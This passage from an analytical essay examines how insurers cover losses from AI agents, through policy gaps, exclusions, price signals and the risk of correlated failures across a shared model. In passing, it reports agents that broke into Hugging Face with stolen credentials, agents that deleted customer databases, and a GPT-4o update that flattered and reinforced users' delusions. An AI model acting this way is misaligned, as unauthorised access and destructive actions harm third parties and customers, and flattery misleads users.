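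*OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* (Rosanes) sets out further questions that the Hugging Face intrusion raised. The table lists them alongside the simpler cases.

| What happens | Policy that might pay | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own agent deletes its data | The company's cyber policy | Whether there was a security event |
| Customers sue the company over lost records | Its errors and omissions policy, which covers faulty services | Whether the insurer has excluded AI errors |
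| A developer's agent breaks into another company | The victim's cyber policy | Whether an agent counts as an attacker |
| The victim sues the developer | The developer's liability policy | Whether the agent's act counts as the developer's negligence |

Rosanes thinks any claim by Hugging Face could be doubtful because many policies require a human attacker. That seems too pessimistic for policies that require only unauthorised access, since the agents used stolen credentials. OpenAI seems to have a weaker case, because an insurer could argue that nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, or that staff had seen warnings for weeks and let the tests continue. Neither company has disclosed a claim, so these questions remain open.

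A company can also buy several policies and find that each leaves out part of the loss, which Fenwick calls "gap risk". A single mistake by an agent might lead to a data breach, a customer lawsuit and a shareholder lawsuit, each involving a different insurer and a different AI clause.

### Claims recorded under other names

In November 2026 Allianz Commercial, which insures businesses, published a report on AI losses. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) says Allianz is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros. The German announcement, Allianz Suisse's *Gemeldete Schäden KI-Schäden spiegeln tatsächliches Risiko nicht wider*, describes these sums as reserves, money an insurer sets aside for claims it may have to pay.

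Allianz's examples are vehicle accidents blamed on faulty AI safety systems and shareholders' lawsuits over misleading statements about AI. None involves an agent that deleted data or spent money. Allianz expects such cases to cost the insurance industry around $100 million, and AI would not rank among the 20 largest causes of commercial claims.

Allianz says the known AI losses are only a small part of the total, because insurers may record an AI loss as a cyber, product liability, crime or management claim. This is especially plausible for agents. A log may not distinguish an agent from the engineer whose credentials it used, so the insurer could pay the claim without learning that an agent was involved.

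But agents may not have caused the hidden losses. Allianz's categories also include claims that a company exaggerated its AI, attacks by criminals who use AI, and outages that last longer because a company depends on AI. Only what it calls a "direct AI loss" resembles an agent's own mistake, and even that includes bad advice that a person then follows. Allianz sells insurance, so it has a commercial reason to say that the danger is larger than it looks. Allianz's earlier *AI Risk* was more measured, describing the claims picture as "still relatively calm" while warning that losses tend to lag behind adoption.

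A survey by the broker Gallagher suggests that some AI claims are being paid. One in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year, and just over half of those clients had full cover, according to Business Insurance's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change*. "AI-related" could mean a deepfake fraud or a copyright dispute, so the survey doesn't show that any insurer has paid for an agent's mistake. No such payment is publicly known, but this is only modest evidence for optimism about agent failures, because most claims stay private and disputed ones can take years to settle.

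### Cyber prices are still falling

Cyber insurance prices have been falling, whereas the warning sign would be a rise. Rates fell by 13% in 2025 and by about another 5% in 2026, the fourth year of decline, according to Insurance Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (October 2026).

The average cyber claim at large American businesses more than doubled in 2025, to over $4.4 million, while claims became 34% less frequent, according to figures from the insurer Chubb reported by Insurance Journal. Together, these changes raised the expected cost of claims per company by at least 32% (0.66 × 2 = 1.32). Rates in the wider market fell anyway, probably because insurers were competing for customers, so falling prices are poor evidence that the risk is falling.

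Cyber insurance prices may soon stop falling. Snape (2026) reports in *Cyber rates keep falling* that insurers are paying out a growing share of their premiums in claims. If prices do rise, attacks by criminals would be a likelier cause than accidents involving companies' own agents. Clients of the broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to CNA's *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows*. Marsh's Meredith Schnur attributes a significant number of these incidents to attackers who use AI. If insurers raised every customer's price by 20% to cover such attacks, the increase would not show whether agents' accidents are staying bounded.

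Forecasts of growth in the cyber insurance market are no better as a signal. CNA cites an estimate that total premiums worldwide will rise 6.9% in 2026, but the total can grow even as each policy gets cheaper, if more companies buy one.

The relevant price measure for agents is the difference in premiums between firms that run them and otherwise similar firms that don't. There seem to be no published figures for this. Fenwick says that some insurers are raising premiums for AI risks or asking more questions, but gives no amounts.

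Many business policies renew on 1 January, but as of early December 2026 insurers' terms for January 2027 are not public. The choice between excluding AI and charging more to cover it is still contested. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh earns its money by arranging cover, so it would prefer insurers to keep offering it. The Big “I” article on filing trends reports that analysts at Insuraviews, which tracks insurers' filings, expect some insurers to exclude AI completely and others to make exceptions for AI use that customers disclose and auditors can check. Insurers who make such exceptions would have a reason to find out which customers run agents, and might eventually have the data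 to price the risk.

### Why insurers excluded AI

Judging by the dates, the exclusions were probably not a response to losses caused by agents. ISO published its forms in July 2025, the same month Replit's agent deleted a customer's database, and insurers began filing them in August. Rosanes reports that monthly filings peaked in February 2026, which was two months before PocketOS lost its database and five months before the Hugging Face intrusion.

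Lawsuits over what AI systems write are a better explanation for the new exclusions. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports two cases that insurers cited. In one, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google for at least $110 million over false statements in an AI-written search summary. In the other, Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. Insurers also mentioned that agents could lead to future claims, but neither case involved an agent acting on another system.

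AI-related lawsuits also rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal. Patents, copyright, and personal claims such as misuse of private data each accounted for about a tenth of the cases. Given this growth, an insurer would have good reason to exclude generative AI even if AI agents worked perfectly.

Insurers seem to have treated AI much like the other risks they were excluding at the time, such as long-lasting industrial chemicals. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions filed in early 2026 were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a customer's ordinary cover runs out. These policies made up about the same share of all exclusion filings (5,498 of 13,858) in the ten types of insurance that the Big “I” article lists, so the AI figure alone doesn't suggest that insurers feared enormous losses from AI.

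An insurer that refuses to cover an agent may be unable to find a cap on the losses, which gives critics a better argument than the number of filings does. If a failure is bounded, the insurer knows the largest possible claim and can set a price with hardly any claims history. The suspicion is reasonable for agents with broad access, but the standard exclusions can't confirm it, because they apply equally to a chatbot's defamatory sentence, which has no fixed cap either.

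The exclusions would probably have appeared whether or not the optimists are right, so they should barely change anyone's confidence. They also don't meet the fourth warning sign. More than three large insurers have sought permission to withdraw cover, but the exclusions don't single out firms that run agents, and the insurers haven't said they are doing so because of claims they paid over agents.

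### Prices that would be better evidence

Suppose that in 2028 several insurers have two years of claims from companies that run agents, and charge them 30% more than similar companies without agents. The gap widens at each renewal as more claims arrive. That would count strongly against the optimists, especially if the insurers also raised prices for companies with spending limits and protected backups, because it would suggest that the usual caps on losses weren't working.

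The optimists would have a good case if the extra charge shrank as claims data accumulated, and if insurers removed their exclusions and raised their sublimits while still making a profit. The profit matters because an insurer can also cut prices to win customers and later lose money. A large discount for companies with enforced spending limits would also support the optimists, because it would show that insurers had seen those limits work.

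The price of cover for very large losses would be even more informative, because it depends on how insurers expect losses to vary in size. Suppose an insurer charges $10,000 to cover the part of a loss between $1 million and $2 million. Under the Pareto model, ignoring expenses and capital, the fair price for covering the part between $10 million and $20 million depends on the tail index. A lower index means that huge losses are more common.

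| Tail index | Price for the part between $1 million and $2 million | Price for the part between $10 million and $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $10,000 | About $3,200 |
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.7 | $10,000 | About $20,000 |

Real insurers would include a larger charge for capital in the price of the larger cover, so a price of $12,000 wouldn't prove that the index is below 1. But if the larger cover's price fell from $20,000 to $3,000 over several years while the smaller cover's price stayed the same, insurers would be betting their own money that agents' losses rarely become enormous.

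Outsiders may be able to see some of these prices, because insurers file many of their rates with state regulators and companies such as Insuraviews collect them. But large companies usually negotiate their cover privately, so the prices that would be most informative about a $100 million loss are the hardest to find.

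## The risk that one model fails for thousands of insured companies at once

Insurers sell very little cover for very large AI losses, which is partly why prices for it are hard to find. They worry less about a single big accident than about a fault in a popular model that brings claims from thousands of customers in the same week. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed public study of this danger.

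### An insurer's warning

Its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that insures, audits and certifies AI agents. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist was an early employee of Anthropic, and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani helped run METR. The 37 listed authors include one researcher each from Anthropic and OpenAI, along with staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon. Some only reviewed a section, and according to a disclaimer, those other than Trout don't necessarily endorse every claim.

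AIUC makes money if companies worry enough about agents to buy cover. It also owns one of the four safety standards that the study compares, which the study discloses as a conflict of interest. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI policies. Dattani replied that businesses can't adopt AI until they know somebody has measured and managed the risk. That reply may explain why companies want cover, but it doesn't show that AIUC's numbers are right.

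### Where the numbers come from

The best-known figure is that silent cover accounts for over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents. Trout and colleagues took it from an Aon fact sheet and don't explain how Aon measured it. Measuring it must be difficult, because an insurer may not know which of its customers run agents. The figure also dates from March 2026, and some insurers have since added exclusions or express cover. Because it is only a share of exposure, it doesn't show how much insurers will have to pay.

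The claim that incidents are becoming more severe rests on a few examples, including a discount that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022, Wolf River Electric's 2025 lawsuit against Google, and a growing number of lawsuits over deaths. Most of these concern something a chatbot wrote, and many are allegations that no court has ruled on.

The largest loss also tends to grow as the number of losses grows. AIUC's index of AI incidents rose to 3.8 times its 2023 level by 2025. Under the Pareto model with a tail index of 1, that increase would typically make the largest loss about 3.8 times as big, even if the average incident were no more dangerous.

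AIUC's index of AI use grew about 19-fold over the same period, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. This supports the optimists' view, but the incident index has only three yearly values and combines news reports and lawsuits with counts of accounts that AI companies banned.

The third number, $100 billion in direct damage, is for a hypothetical scenario with no assigned probability. To support it, Trout and colleagues cite two older studies of imagined cyber catastrophes, one of them an attack on the US power grid, rather than data on AI losses. They compare the possible aftermath to that of the 11 September 2001 attacks, and argue that the direct damage could lead to several trillion dollars of lost output if insurers withdrew cover and companies stopped adopting AI.

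The 2001 attacks are weak support for a thirtyfold knock-on effect, from $100 billion to $3 trillion. In 2026 dollars, the study puts the loss of life and property at $56 billion and the total cost, including lost output, at about $150 billion, which is less than three times the direct loss. Trout and colleagues could reply that the government kept the total down by helping to restart the insurance market after the attacks. Even so, the $100 billion figure is more useful as a disaster scenario for insurers to plan for than as a forecast.

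### Why a shared cause matters more than the average loss

The argument about correlation doesn't depend on these figures. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of an agent failure that costs $1 million. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, totaling $100 million.

If the failures are independent, the number of claims has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. A one-in-a-hundred year is about 2.3 standard deviations above the average of 100 claims, so the insurer pays roughly 123 claims, or $123 million. If all the failures instead share one cause that has a 1% chance of occurring each year, the average annual cost is still $100 million, but the insurer pays $10 billion about once a century and nothing in other years.

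A shared cause of failure raises the premium more than tenfold. To survive the one-in-a-hundred year, the insurer needs $23 million of capital beyond its expected claims if failures are independent, and $9.9 billion if they share a cause. If investors want a 10% return on that capital, each company pays $230 a year for it if failures are independent and $99,000 if they share a cause. Expected claims add $10,000 in both cases. Hardly any company would pay $109,000 a year for a policy that pays at most $1 million.

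Real failures would probably be a mixture of independent and shared ones. The last row of this table assumes that most are independent but that one common fault hits every customer about once in 1,000 years.

| Type of failure | Average year | One-in-100 year | One-in-200 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | $100 million | $123 million | $126 million |
| All from one cause | $100 million | $10 billion | $10 billion |
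| Mixture | $100 million | $112 million | $115 million |

The mixture looks safer than full independence in both of the bad years, although it includes a possible $10 billion loss. Regulators commonly require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a one-in-200 year, so an insurer could pass that test comfortably and still be ruined by a shared fault.

Adding customers makes an insurer's yearly losses more predictable only if the customers' failures are independent. If they are, a one-in-a-hundred bad year would cost about 23% more than an average year for an insurer with 10,000 customers, but only about 2% more for one with a million. If a shared cause, such as a flaw in a model they all use, can make every customer fail at once, doubling the number of customers doubles the worst loss.

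Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central. He thinks they can't absorb thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a failure in a widely used model. Five hundred claims of $1 million would also total $500 million, so the problem is that nobody can say whether a common fault would produce 500 claims or 50,000. Kalinich is also one of the study's listed authors, so his view isn't independent support for it.

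Insurers can spread part of a shared loss through *reinsurance*, which is insurance they buy from other insurers. A reinsurer can use the same capital to cover both hurricanes and AI failures, because major losses from both are unlikely in the same year. This makes a $10 billion loss much more manageable than the example suggests, and Trout and colleagues think private insurers could cope with catastrophes in the low tens of billions. But an AI disaster could push down the share prices of AI companies, so insurers' investments might lose value just as the claims arrived.

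### How many companies share a model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. They cite a 2025 report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and elsewhere describe the same figure as a share of the market. An insurer needs each developer's share of users, which could be different because a few heavy users could make up much of the market. If the three developers had equal shares of users totalling 80%, a fault at one of them would reach about 27% of users. In the example with 10,000 companies, the largest loss would then fall from $10 billion to $2.7 billion.

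Some faults could affect insured companies whichever model they use. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing that agents run on, and many agents connect to other software through the same protocol. A flaw that could have exposed customer data affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce. A court ruling that made companies liable for a common kind of agent error could also lead to claims against users of every model. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways AI losses could accumulate across different types of insurance, so insurers that don't sell AI cover could face losses too.

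A single update can quickly change a model for everyone who uses it. In 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, found that the model had started to reinforce some users' delusions, and reversed the update a week later. No wave of insurance claims seems to have followed, but an agent with access to bank accounts could do far more damage in a week.

Differences between companies would normally limit how many of them a shared fault harms. Suppose that 2,700 of the 10,000 companies use the affected developer's models, and half of those companies run the faulty version. A fifth of those have settings that trigger the fault, and a third of those let the agent change data without approval. That leaves 90 companies with $90 million in total losses, less than the insurer pays in an average year.

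That reassuring result depends on companies' versions, settings and permissions being unrelated to one another. Companies that install a new version first may also give agents the widest permissions. If all 1,350 companies on the affected version had the risky settings and permissions, the loss would be $1.35 billion. Permissions are the most reliable of these limits on the loss because another system enforces them, whereas versions and settings differ mostly by chance.

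Switching to another developer's model offers only partial protection. Trout and colleagues report that most companies building AI applications keep a second developer's model ready. This works well in an outage, because the failure is obvious. But if an agent keeps running and corrupts records without anyone noticing, the company has no reason to switch. The second model might also make the same mistake, as agents running on five different models did when Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated past accidents.

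Because AI develops quickly, companies may replace their models every few months. That gives a flaw less time to cause losses, but each replacement can bring a new flaw to all of the companies.

Insurers can't yet estimate these fractions for their own customers. They can't see which models customers run or how customers control them, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. An insurer might therefore believe it has spread its risk across hospitals, shops and law firms when most of them depend on one model.

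### Who would pay for a catastrophe

Private cover is small compared with the losses that worry insurers. CSIS says OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million in cover. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told Hindustan Times that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to start by pooling their data on incidents and claims. They cite a project in which insurers shared malpractice claims with American anaesthetists, who used them to develop safer practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the study attributes part of the decline to the project. Shared data should similarly help with accidents that recur, such as deleted databases. It would reveal much less about a failure that could hit many companies at once but has never happened, so insurers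 would also need to record which models, cloud services and tools their customers share.

A second proposal is a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own. AI developers would cover one another's catastrophic losses, as American nuclear operators do through their own mutual. Each member would have a strong reason to inspect the others, since it would help pay for their accidents. But there are only a few leading developers. If five of them shared a $13 billion loss equally, each would owe $2.6 billion, possibly while customers were abandoning all five companies' products.

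*Catastrophe bonds* would bring in money from other investors, who deposit, say, $500 million in a trust and receive a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens, the trust uses the deposit to pay claims. Otherwise, the investors get it back. The money is set aside from the start, so nobody has to worry that the insurer will run out. However, these bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover, and investors would know far less about the risk than the developers do.

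For the largest disasters, the study recommends a government backstop, meaning a promise to pay losses above a certain level. It treats losses over $50 billion as practically uninsurable by private companies. American nuclear power already has a backstop. Insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the industry together pays about the next $13 billion, and the government deals with the rest. CSIS wants Congress to prepare something similar for AI.

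A backstop would protect victims and could stop insurers from withdrawing suddenly. It could also encourage developers to take more risk at taxpayers' expense, unless the government charged for it and required safeguards in return. According to the study, governments tend to rescue important industries anyway, so taxpayers may have to pay even if the government never promised a backstop.

All four proposals help measure or pay for a loss, but only some would make it less likely, and none guarantees a limit on the damage. Trout and colleagues also suggest a circuit breaker that slows or isolates large numbers of agents when they start to behave abnormally. This would be a better limit, but most existing circuit breakers protect a single organisation from overload.

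### Signs that insurers consider the risk uninsurable

An exclusion specifically for failures that hit many companies at once would be more informative than the broad AI exclusions insurers have filed so far. If insurers covered errors by a company's own agents but refused to cover losses from a failure at the model's developer, it would show that they can price separate accidents but not a shared one.

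Some insurers already exclude large outages at model developers, and the AIUC study recommends excluding upstream failures more generally for now. These exclusions may be hard to enforce, since an investigator would have to determine whether the model or the customer's own setup caused the loss.

| Step | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Most large insurers exclude failures at a model's developer but cover other agent errors | They can't find a limit on the common loss |
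| Reinsurers refuse AI losses across whole portfolios | Insurers can't pass the risk on, even at a high price |
| The largest available policies stay below $100 million while customers seek billions in cover | Demand exists, but insurers won't risk enough capital |
| Insurers make their AI cover conditional on a government backstop | They regard the largest losses as beyond private insurance |

A refusal by reinsurers to cover AI risk would be the strongest of these signs, because reinsurers specialise in rare, expensive disasters. Insurers pass about half of their cyber premiums to reinsurers, so if reinsurers withdrew, many insurers would have to cut their own AI cover. A call for government help is weaker evidence, since an industry has an obvious reason to want taxpayers to bear its worst losses.

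Limits on payouts for AI claims are also weaker evidence than refusals to cover AI. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) recommends a separate cap on total AI claims and more reinsurance while claims data are scarce. An insurer that follows this advice still accepts some of the risk.

These steps would show that insurers couldn't identify a limit on their losses, not that a catastrophe was likely. Insurers could take all of them before a single failure had hit many customers at once, and they would be right not to wait for one. Evidence that insurers could limit their losses would be several of them offering $1 billion policies that expressly cover a failure at the model's developer, with reinsurers sharing the loss and no government guarantee.
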